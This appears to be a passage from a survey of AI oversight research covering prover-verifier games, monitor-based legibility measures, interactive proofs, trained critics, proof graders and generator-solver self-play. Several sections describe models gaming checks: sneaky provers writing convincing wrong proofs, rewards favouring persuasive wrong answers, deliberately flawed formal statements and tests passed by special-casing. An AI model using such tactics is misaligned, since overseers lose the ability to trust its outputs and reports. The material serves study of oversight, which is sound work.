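Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This is much weaker than faithfulness to the solver's reasoning. The translator is prompted to keep the same reasoning, but the reward depends only on the answer, so the translator could replace every step.

They prove that if the verifier commits first, the verifier and translator are at an equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. Completeness here doesn't require the solver to get every problem right.

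The table gives the accuracy of each system on 1,024 held-out grade-school problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator (decoupled game) | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy had to be almost the same as the solver's. This shows that the game doesn't have to reduce accuracy, although it requires a second model to write another solution. Whether the proofs became easier to check is a separate question, which Kim and Lee didn't test with people. Their evidence for better legibility is that the proofs generally became shorter and more structured.

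The ordinary game could probably have done better here. It kept only about a quarter of the improvement from training for correctness, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of the loss. The models were also small and old. The solver and translator were both 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters.

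A sample proof suggests that shorter proofs aren't always better. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before the game, the translator's proof was wordy but included every step, ending with 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the proof gave 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then stated the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's proof had the same two steps but gave the answer as 126. A reader would need the missing addition to tell the two proofs apart. This is only one example, but Kim and Lee present the shorter proof as an improvement.

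With a solver that is wrong on 43% of problems, the translator must also write proofs of those wrong answers. Kim and Lee point out that in these cases both of the translator's roles amount to tricking the verifier.

Their training reward partly addresses this. When the solver is wrong, a translation that scores above average with the verifier loses points equal to its normalized score, while one that scores below average loses 2 points. But with four translations per problem, the normalized score can't exceed about 1.7, so an above-average translation always loses less than a below-average one. The translator therefore does best by making its case for the wrong answer slightly more convincing than average. The theorem's sound verifier would reject every proof of a wrong answer, but a real verifier might accept some.

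### How much a weaker model can learn from the reasoning

Human tests are expensive, so Roytburg and colleagues propose an automatic measure called *transfer utility*. It applies to a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. A weaker model reads the beginning of the trace and then finishes the problem itself. The more often it succeeds with only part of the trace, the higher the score. For a single trace and a single weak model, the score is

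$$U = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} S(x)$$

where X is a set of stopping points, such as 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the trace. S(x) is 1 if the weak model gets the right answer after reading the first x per cent, and 0 if it doesn't.

For example, suppose a trace for the library problem has ten sentences, and the sixth works out that today's total is 126. If the weak model succeeds whenever it has read at least six sentences, it succeeds at five of the ten stopping points, and the transfer utility is 0.5. If the trace instead jumps to 168 in the last sentence, the weak model might succeed only at the end, for a transfer utility of 0.1. The actual measure uses steps of 2% and averages results over many problems and two weak models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B.

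A trace that stated the answer in its first sentence could score 1 without showing any reasoning. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the part of each trace before the answer appeared. The rankings stayed broadly similar, but Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on mathematics and from second to ninth on science.

The study covered 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from a law school admissions test. More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. The published 95% interval, from −0.42 to −0.36, reflects uncertainty about the traces but not about the choice of models. With only 12 models, a different selection could give quite a different correlation.

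The table shows results for five of the models on mathematics. The last column is Phi-3-Mini's F1 score at identifying faulty traces on problems that most of the models got wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens per trace | Transfer utility | Monitor's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
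| Magistral-Small | 85% | 684 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84% | 610 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking was almost as accurate as GPT-OSS-120B and had much higher transfer utility, so a model can be accurate and still have high transfer utility. But its traces were nearly four times as long, and across the models and subjects, the correlation between transfer utility and trace length was 0.68. A weak model may benefit from extra steps that a person with 45 seconds wouldn't have time to read.

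Transfer utility predicted a monitor's success best on mathematics. Its correlation with Phi-3-Mini's F1 score was 0.81 on the models' natural errors and 0.85 on errors inserted by another model. Adjusting for length reduced these to 0.58 and 0.75. On the logic puzzles with inserted errors, traces with higher transfer utility led to fewer false alarms but didn't help the monitor find more errors. On the science questions, no positive relationship remained after adjusting for length. Phi-3-Mini was barely better than chance at judging those traces, probably because it lacked the necessary scientific knowledge.

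The monitor's ability mattered on mathematics too. Llama-3.2-1B did worse than chance at detecting inserted errors, and its F1 score was lower for models with higher transfer utility. Similarly, very weak judges in the debate experiments couldn't use good arguments.

None of these models had been trained to fool the monitor. Traces can help a weak model when they are correct and mislead it when they are written to deceive, so transfer utility covers only part of what Kirchner and colleagues mean by legibility. Roytburg and colleagues didn't test whether transfer utility predicts how well people check a trace. When they compared only problems that every model had solved, the scores from three existing reward models were almost unrelated to transfer utility, so they suggest adding legibility to the training reward.

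### Changing how people see the reasoning

Later human studies have examined how to present reasoning. Changing the presentation requires no retraining, so it does not reduce the model's accuracy. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared ordinary step-by-step text with three interactive formats in a controlled study. People checked reasoning faster and more accurately with the interactive formats.

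*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes a more demanding test than a true-or-false verdict. It measures whether people can find the step where an error begins, and whether their trust matches the evidence the format shows them. Locating the error matters because a contractor who guesses at a true-or-false verdict will be right about half the time, and one who rejects an incorrect solution for a bad reason still gets credit. The paper also notes that people check an answer only when checking takes little effort, so a format that works under test conditions may go unused in practice.

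Better formatting can make a step easier to find, but it can't restore a step the model left out, such as the addition in the library problem.

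## Interactive proofs, trained critics and proof graders

The verifiers in OpenAI's prover-verifier game scored finished solutions and couldn't question the prover. In an *interactive proof*, an idea introduced in 1985, the verifier asks questions that the prover can't predict, which lets the verifier catch false claims it couldn't check on its own.

### The colour-blind verifier

Mathew (2011) introduces interactive proofs with two apples, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. A prover wants to convince a colour-blind verifier that they differ. The verifier hides the apples behind its back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether it swapped them. A prover who sees two colours can always answer correctly. If the apples are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and is right half the time.

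The chance that a lying prover survives k rounds is therefore

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^k$$

which is about 1 in 1,000 after ten rounds and 1 in a million after twenty. An honest prover passes every round. The method works only if the prover can't see the coin.

The same trick can show that two networks of points and lines differ by more than their labels. The verifier picks one network at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which network it started from. If the two differ only in their labels, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the prover has to guess.

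With enough rounds, interactive proofs can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class that debate covers in theory. They need only one prover, because the verifier's random questions replace debate's critic. But someone has to design those questions and prove that they expose a false claim often enough.

### When both players learn the protocol

Hammond and Adam-Day studied interactive proofs in which neural networks have to learn the questions and answers from labelled examples. In theory, the problems such a game can cover depend on the number of messages and provers. If the prover sends one message and the verifier just decides, as in the original prover-verifier game, the game covers only NP. Several rounds of questions extend it to PSPACE. Adding a second prover that can't communicate with the first extends it to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.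 The verifier can then check the two provers' answers against each other.

They also fix the flaw shown by their counterexample, in which a verifier does well on average by ignoring rare inputs. If training instead penalizes the verifier for its performance on its worst input, the equilibria in which it commits to a strategy first correspond to valid proof systems. Measuring the worst case over all inputs is impractical, so they suggest adding an adversary that searches for inputs on which the verifier does badly.

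The first experiment used pairs of graphs with about ten nodes each. A verifier that could question a single prover learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly, while the other protocols brought no improvement. This difference is probably due more to the task than to the protocols, since the task has a simple solution that requires asking a question and is harder to learn with two provers.

The second, more realistic experiment used GPT-4o as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o mini as the verifier to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the multi-round protocols with one and two provers improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. The two-prover protocol also had the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in every one of ten attempts.

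However, the lone verifier was at a disadvantage because its training kept only the examples it had judged correctly, which reinforced its initial habit of rejecting most programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true labels, its accuracy rose a lot, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little. Much of the 11% may therefore reflect a badly trained baseline. The experiments also didn't use the worst-case training the theory calls for.

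### A guarantee for each answer

A learned verifier can always have a weakness that nobody has found. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, avoid this by training only the prover. People write the verifier as an ordinary program and prove that it is sound. For every question x, every wrong answer y and every prover P, however powerful,

$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P] \le s$$

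where s is a small number fixed by the program's design.

One of their examples is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose a model says that the answer for 1,071 and 462 is 21. As proof, it gives the numbers −3 and 7, because

$$-3 \times 1071 + 7 \times 462 = 21$$

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 21 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 21. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 21, which means that s is zero here.

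If a model has 99% accuracy on a test, its user can't tell from that score whether a particular answer is wrong. With a sound verifier, the user can check each answer and discard any that the model fails to prove, so the model's weaknesses make it less useful but not less safe.

A model can give correct answers much more often than it can prove them. Amit and colleagues trained a very small transformer (6.3 million parameters) on numbers up to 10,000. It gave the right divisor 98.8% of the time but proved it only 60.3% of the time. The proof rate rose to 78.3% with reinforcement learning that rewarded accepted proofs, and to 96.0% when ordinary training included intermediate steps of the calculation.

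Amit and colleagues regard RLVR as an implementation of their reinforcement learning method. But when RLVR uses an answer key, users can't run the check after training because they don't have the key. A self-proving model needs a verifier that works without an answer key, and somebody has to write a new one for each kind of task.

### When the verifier is a person

Unlike a program, a human verifier sometimes carries out a check incorrectly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) works out what a tired or inexpert human verifier can still guarantee.

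In its main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer lists all J requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. In each round, the organizer picks one at random and checks it against the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, a correctly performed check misses it with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J. If the organizer performs a check correctly with probability at least c, the chance of passing a false claim is at most

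$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q)$$

The organizer rejects the schedule as soon as one check fails, and accepts it once the product of the q̄ values for the passed checks falls below a chosen limit, such as 5%. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most 5%, regardless of the model's output.

More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the model answers adequately 99% of the time and the organizer checks correctly 99% of the time, the chance of accepting a good schedule is guaranteed to be at least about 90% after five checks, but only about 37% after fifty.

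Random checks aren't always worthwhile. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, even a flawless organizer would need 299 random checks to get the chance of missing the conflict below 5%, which is more work than reading the whole list. The method works much better when each check is likely to expose an error. To test a claimed product of two matrices, for example, a verifier can multiply both sides by the same random vector and compare the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time.

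The paper compares five such checks with multiplying the matrices directly, given the same total effort. The bound on false acceptance is 3.3% for the five checks and 6.2% for direct multiplication, in which a person is more likely to make a mistake. These figures depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, its bound falls to 3.4%.

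The guarantee holds only if the claim is definitely true or false and does not change during the review. Someone must also know how often each check would expose a false claim and how often the person would perform it correctly, even when the model is trying to mislead. The organizer can follow up on suspicious answers but must keep a fixed chance of making a random check instead. The study had no human participants. In simulations with a second model as the verifier, answers accepted without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

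### Critics trained on planted bugs

Most code reviews and essays have no check with a known error rate. A developer can instead train a critic to point out flaws, but somebody has to know where the flaws are to reward the critic for finding them.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic on code with deliberately planted bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They could consult an existing critic, and OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4-class critic, with RLHF. The person planting the bug has a role like that of the sneaky prover in a prover-verifier game, but also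 supplies a reference answer by describing the bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critique was better.

Raters preferred model critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally. The contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. But they wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the relevant software libraries, and McAleese and colleagues think that some people could outperform the models.

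CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than people did. Critiques with more comments caught more real bugs but also contained more spurious ones. People who started from CriticGPT's draft could delete its bad comments, and these teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewing the answer with the critique found a substantial problem 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates the critic's effect on raters, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training on the corrected ratings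 produces a better model.

OpenAI later trained a successor, a code reviewer that, unlike CriticGPT, can search the whole codebase and run programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. It also reviews every proposed change inside OpenAI, where authors alter their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

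The designers accepted that it would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy reviewer. They want each comment to have a high value of

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

where the C terms are the cost that a correct comment saves, the cost of checking the comment and the harm from a false alarm. A verifier used as a training reward needs the opposite balance, since a false alarm there wastes no developer's time. Trębacz and colleagues therefore keep the two separate. The reviewer has no opponent, so this is production use of a trained critic but not of an adversarial game. It also shares an underlying model with the code generator, and the team watches for signs that the model is learning to get past its own checks.

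### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the critic's critic

A false report of an error can be harder to dismiss in mathematics than in code, because nobody can run a proof to see if it fails. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language, using a learned verifier to supply the reward because an answer key can't catch faulty reasoning and many proof problems have no final number to check.

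The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs. If their score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that it follows the required format. This reward has a loophole. A verifier that gives a bad proof a zero earns full marks even if every flaw it lists is imaginary.

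Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the flaws listed by the verifier exist and justify its score. They trained the meta-verifier on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. Because the meta-verifier also measured report quality, some of the improvement may come from the verifier learning to write reports that the meta-verifier rates highly.

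Li and colleagues describe this training as debate-like because one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. But the incentives differ, because a debate critic can earn reward by nitpicking a correct proof if it convinces the judge, while this verifier loses reward for reporting a flaw when the expert found none.

The proof generator must also assess its own work. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors. Its reward is

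$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is the accuracy of the generator's own score, calculated with the same formula as R_score, multiplied by the meta-verification rating of its self-assessment. The table shows some examples, assuming the correct format and a perfect rating for each honest assessment.

| Proof | Generator's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
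| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.62 |
| Fatal flaw | Fatal flaw | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | Complete | 0 |

Admitting a failure therefore pays better than hiding it, but fixing the proof pays best.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. The researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used meta-verification to check the flaws it reported. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no flaw was confirmed, it received a perfect score of 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely. However, if the verifier always misses a flaw, the proof receives a perfect score, which teaches the next verifier to accept that flaw.

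In the final tests, one model both wrote and checked the proofs. It first wrote 64 proofs of each problem and assessed each proof 64 times. It then revised the best ones until one passed all 64 checks, or up to 16 times. Human experts graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and the model usually identified real flaws in its attempts at the others.

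This is good evidence that a learned grader can guide a model to correct proofs, but weaker evidence that the grader is robust. The generator earned reward when the verifier accepted a wrong proof, but no model was trained specifically to write wrong proofs that would pass, as a sneaky prover is. Passing 64 checks is also much weaker evidence than passing 64 rounds with the colour-blind verifier, where each coin toss gives a liar an independent one in two chance of failing. The same model does all 64 checks, so a flaw that it can't recognize may pass every time.

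### Referees that can't be persuaded

Proof assistants such as Lean avoid this problem by checking every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. A confident tone or a note claiming that a reviewer approved the proof has no effect, and a proof with a gap always fails unless the checker has a bug. Amit and colleagues point out that models trained to write proofs for such systems are self-proving models.

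The remaining risk is that the formal theorem may not match the informal claim, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes. Suppose someone translates a problem about whole numbers into Lean and accidentally requires n to be both greater than 5 and less than 5. No such number exists, so any conclusion about n follows, and Lean will correctly accept a proof that establishes nothing about the original problem. A model that writes the formal statements and is also rewarded for accepted proofs could learn to introduce such errors deliberately.

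Developers still need learned graders because these graders can work with ordinary prose and with subjects that nobody has formalized. When a problem can be formalized, a person or a learned grader can check that the formal statement means what it should, and Lean can check the proof. The statement may be a few lines long even when the proof runs to thousands.

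## Problem generators and solvers that train each other

RLVR needs a large supply of problems with known answers, and people have written most of them. In generator-solver games, the generator writes the problems, and training rewards it for those at the edge of the solver's ability. As the solver improves, earlier problems become too easy to earn a reward, so the generator has to write harder ones.

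Training a problem generator and a solver together is mostly meant to make the solver more capable, not to improve oversight. But it still requires a way to decide which answers are right, and newly generated problems have no existing answer key.

The idea is older than language models. In asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in 2017, one agent did something in a simulated world, such as switching off a light, and a second agent had to repeat or undo it. The first agent was rewarded when the second took longer than the first had. It couldn't set an impossible task because it had just done the task itself. Later work on regret-based environment design dealt with impossible tasks differently. A generator built an environment such as a maze, and its reward was the score of a helper agent minus the score of the agent in training. The generator earned nothing for a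 maze with no exit, because both agents failed.

### How hard a task should be

The algorithms that train these solvers compare several attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If p is the chance of success, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is one half, but only 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use this argument to justify a generator reward that peaks at one half:

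$$r = 1 - 2\,\big|\hat p - \tfrac12\big|$$

Here p̂ is an estimate of the solver's success rate. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a different formula:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat p = 0 \text{ or } \hat p = 1 \\ 1 - \hat p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table shows what each formula pays.

| Solve rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
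| R-Zero | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the generator the highest reward for tasks that the solver almost never gets right. A task that the solver gets right once in ten attempts gets a reward of 0.9, while one that it never solves gets zero. The tasks with the highest reward are therefore only slightly easier than tasks with no reward.

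Neither game is zero-sum. In R-Zero, the generator gains from making a task harder only until the solve rate falls to one half. Below that, both players do better if the task gets easier. In Absolute Zero, the players' interests conflict at every solve rate above zero, but the generator also loses if the solver always fails.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried a zero-sum version. A single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote instructions as the generator and followed them as the solver. A reward model scored the responses, and the generator's reward was the negative of the average score. (Generators of harmful prompts are often rewarded in a similar way.) In some runs, the game degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, whether or not that helped.

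To prevent this, the researchers had the original model rate the quality of each exchange and added the rating to both players' rewards. This meant the game was no longer zero-sum, and they found that training could continue more or less indefinitely. The resulting model won 40.6% of comparisons with the starting model, while the zero-sum version won 40.1% and a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions won 40.9%. Because some comparisons end in ties, a copy of the starting model would win only about a third.

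The quality rating didn't keep the tasks realistic, and the reward didn't include a check for physical accuracy. After 1,000 training iterations, the generator produced a task requesting instructions for building a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using one scuba tank. The solver's answer included a warning that this might be impossible, but it gave a design anyway. It also gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when the true figure is about 11 times.

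### Letting the solver vote

R-Zero has no outside source of truth. It starts with two copies of the same base model and repeats these steps:

1. The generator trains for five steps against a fixed solver, using the reward above minus a penalty for writing similar questions in the same batch.
2. The generator writes 8,000 mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the question's *pseudo-label*, which stands in for the correct answer.
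3. The researchers keep a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
4. The solver trains for 15 steps, earning 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

p̂ therefore measures how often the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. Suppose the solver gives the right answer three times, the same wrong answer six times and a different wrong answer once. Then p̂ is 0.6, the generator earns 0.8, and the question passes the filter. In the last step, training rewards the more common wrong answer and gives the right one no reward.

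Even so, three rounds raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.9%, and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 48.6% to 53.7%. With an untrained generator, the smaller model reached 45.0% and the larger one 52.1%. So about two thirds of the larger model's gain came from practising on questions that the base model could already write, and the rest came from training the generator.

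### Running code

Absolute Zero uses Python to check answers. The generator writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. Suppose the program reverses a word and adds its length to the end, so that "cat" becomes "tac3". The solver may have to predict "tac3" from the program and the input, or find an input that produces "tac3". It may also have to write the program from a description and a few examples. Python then tests the solver's program on examples the solver hasn't seen.

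One model both generates and solves the problems. It started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A Python-based check rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice.

Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score across coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, compared with 48.6% for the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, even though it had trained only on coding tasks. However, the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B already scored 37.0% in mathematics, so much of the gain may come from a base model learning to use knowledge it already had. Results also depend heavily on the starting model, as Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 16.0% to 19.2%.

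### Other automatic referees

A proof checker such as Lean can also verify the solver's work. The generator writes conjectures, and the solver tries to prove them. Any proof Lean accepts is valid, but a failed attempt doesn't show whether the conjecture is false or just hard. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is interesting, so a generator rewarded for problems the solver fails half the time could add clutter to an easy identity until it reaches that rate.

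In software, the generator can plant a bug in a working program for the solver to repair, much as contractors planted bugs to train CriticGPT. The program's tests should pass before the generator plants the bug, fail afterwards and pass again after the repair. The task is always solvable because the original program is a valid repair. But tests check only some of a program's behaviour, so a solver could pass them by handling the tested cases separately and leaving the bug in place.

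*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OPT-Zero, a system that trains a model on planning problems, such as how many tables and chairs a workshop should make to earn the most profit. The generator writes each problem in words, in equations and as code. Optimization software such as Gurobi calculates the best possible result from the equations, while the solver is given only the words and has to write its own equations and code.

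The generator's reward doesn't depend directly on the solve rate. It is the product

$$R = R_{\text{valid}} \times R_{\text{correct}} \times R_{\text{structure}}$$

The first factor is 1 if Gurobi can solve the problem and 0 if it can't. The second is lower if the generator's own code gets the wrong result. The third favours problems whose constraints interact, and the researchers adjust its target as the solver improves.

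Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, OPT-Zero reached an average of 81.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 59.9% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. A specialized model trained on 50,000 annotated examples scored 83.9%. Without generator training, OPT-Zero reached 75.1%, so training the generator helped more here than in the 8B version of R-Zero.

But Gurobi only solves the equations and can't check that they match the story. If the story allows 40 hours of labour but the equations allow 50, a solver that reads the story correctly is marked wrong. Jiang and colleagues discard problems that the solver never gets right, which should remove many of these mismatches, along with some sound problems that are too hard.

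### Documents and human examples

Most subjects have no equivalent of Python or Gurobi. In *SPICE* (2025), the generator reads a document and writes a question with an answer based on it, while the solver has to answer without the document. The generator can therefore ask about things that the model doesn't already know. Its reward for a valid question is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(v-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

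where v is the variance of the solver's results. This again favours a solve rate of one half, which earns 1, while a rate of 0.1 or 0.9 earns about 0.28.

*SPICE* reports gains of 8.9% in mathematics and 9.8% in general reasoning. Other papers report different scores for the version based on Qwen3-8B. One comparison gives an average of 55.4% on nine benchmarks and another gives 53.9%, with the base model at about 50% in both. On one set of competition problems, the two scores are 70.0% and 60.9%. Differences this large make it hard to rank methods that are only a point or two apart.

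Even with a document to work from, the generator may misread it and give a wrong answer. Answers in ordinary prose are also harder to compare. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the same model play a third role, a verifier that decides whether the solver's answer means the same as the generator's. The verifier votes several times and is rewarded when a vote matches the majority. This could make it more consistent without making it more accurate, although the method favours training examples where the majority agrees with a simple text match. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B gained an average of 13.9 percentage points across six tests of reading long documents.

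A small set of human examples can also keep the generator from drifting. In R-Few, the system introduced in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the generator sees up to five human-written examples each time it writes a question, and the solver trains on both human and generated examples. The human examples come from a pool of about 2,300 or 11,600, which is 1% or 5% of a larger dataset. With the larger pool, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 56.7% on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for R-Zero and 56.0% for a model trained on the full dataset. The 4B version averaged 50.7%, well below the 54.3% for the model trained on the full dataset.

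### Why the gains run out

In R-Zero, the pseudo-labels became less accurate as training went on. Huang and colleagues compared labels for 200 questions from each round with GPT-4o's answers. The labels matched 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In a separate check against a Gemini model's answers, accuracy fell more steeply, from 71% to 49% over three rounds and to 42% in the fourth.

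The third-round solver did slightly better than the first-round solver on all three sets of questions, so the decline doesn't mean that the solver was forgetting mathematics. The questions were getting harder, and the first-round solver got 59% of the first set right but only 47% of the third. By choosing questions to which the solver gives inconsistent answers, the generator also chooses the questions where a vote among those answers is least reliable.

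Wrong labels don't fully explain R-Zero's eventual decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after one round, when 71% of its labels were still right. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds, although only 49% of its labels were right by then, and dropped sharply in the fourth. Huang and colleagues suspect *model collapse*, in which a model trained on its own output loses variety and amplifies its biases. Results were worse when the generator and solver shared one set of weights, with performance peaking after the first round and label accuracy falling to 33% by the third.

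Variety is hard to enforce because a generator can rewrite one problem in many ways. Without R-Zero's repetition penalty, the mathematics average fell by 3.3 points. The penalty measures word overlap within a batch, so it misses the same equation in a new story or a question from an earlier batch. OPT-Zero instead limits how many stored problems can share the same structure, such as the same numbers of variables and constraints. It also shows the generator past problems and reuses some to train the solver. Removing this store lowered its average from 81.6% to 72.9%. (Other systems keep pools of past players as well as past problems.)

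Badly worded questions can also earn a high reward. Suppose the generator asks how many even numbers there are between 1 and 10. The answer is five if 10 counts and four if it doesn't. If the solver's answers split evenly, R-Zero gives the generator the full reward of 1 and keeps the question for training. The split comes from the ambiguous wording rather than the difficulty of the math, so the solver learns little of use whichever answer becomes the label.

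### Paying for progress and remembering mistakes

Two methods from 2026 try to choose questions based on what they teach the solver. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *INFUSER* that a question can seem difficult because it is ambiguous or has a wrong reference answer. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes a similar objection to R-Zero's reward, which measures only how confused the solver is.

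INFUSER's generator writes questions and answers from textbook passages. For each question, the researchers estimate u, the direction in which training on it would move the solver's weights. They compare this with v, the direction that would improve the solver's results on a small set of science questions with verified answers. The generator's reward is based on

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

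which is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if the question would make the solver worse. In principle, the generator should be judged by how good the solver becomes after training fully on its questions. That would take far too long, so INFUSER looks only one training step ahead.

Chen and colleagues call this game cooperative by design, because the generator gains by helping the solver rather than defeating it. The players still have different goals. The solver tries to match the generator's answers, even when they are wrong, while the generator tries to improve the solver's results on the verified questions.

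Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, INFUSER had the best average in all four subject areas tested and the best score on 8 of 14 benchmarks. On several of them, its relative gain over the base model exceeded 20%. An 8B generator that kept learning also led to better mathematics and coding results than a fixed 32B reasoning model used as the generator. However, the method still needs some verified questions to guide training, so it reduces the need for human supervision but doesn't remove it.

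*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps R-Zero's voting but adds a record of the solver's mistakes. In its system, DiagEvo, a separate model compares a failed attempt with one that matches the pseudo-label and writes down where the reasoning went wrong. The generator then writes new questions that test the same weakness.

In one case, the solver had to find x in

$$\log_2(x-1) + \log_2(x-5) = 3$$

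The algebra gives two values, 3 + 2√3 and 3 − 2√3, but only the first is above 5, as the logarithms require. The failed attempt didn't check this. DiagEvo recorded the omission and later set a question about √(x + 6) = x, where the algebra gives 3 and −2 but only 3 works. An earlier attempt accepted both values, but a later one rejected −2. Once the solver's answers to questions about a weakness agree at least 70% of the time on average, DiagEvo marks the weakness as mastered and stops targeting it directly.

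DiagEvo also rejects questions with close votes. The most common answer needs at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up, so a vote of six to five fails and a vote of six to three passes. This rule would remove the question about even numbers, but not a question on which most attempts make the same mistake. In that case, DiagEvo might record the correct reasoning as the error.

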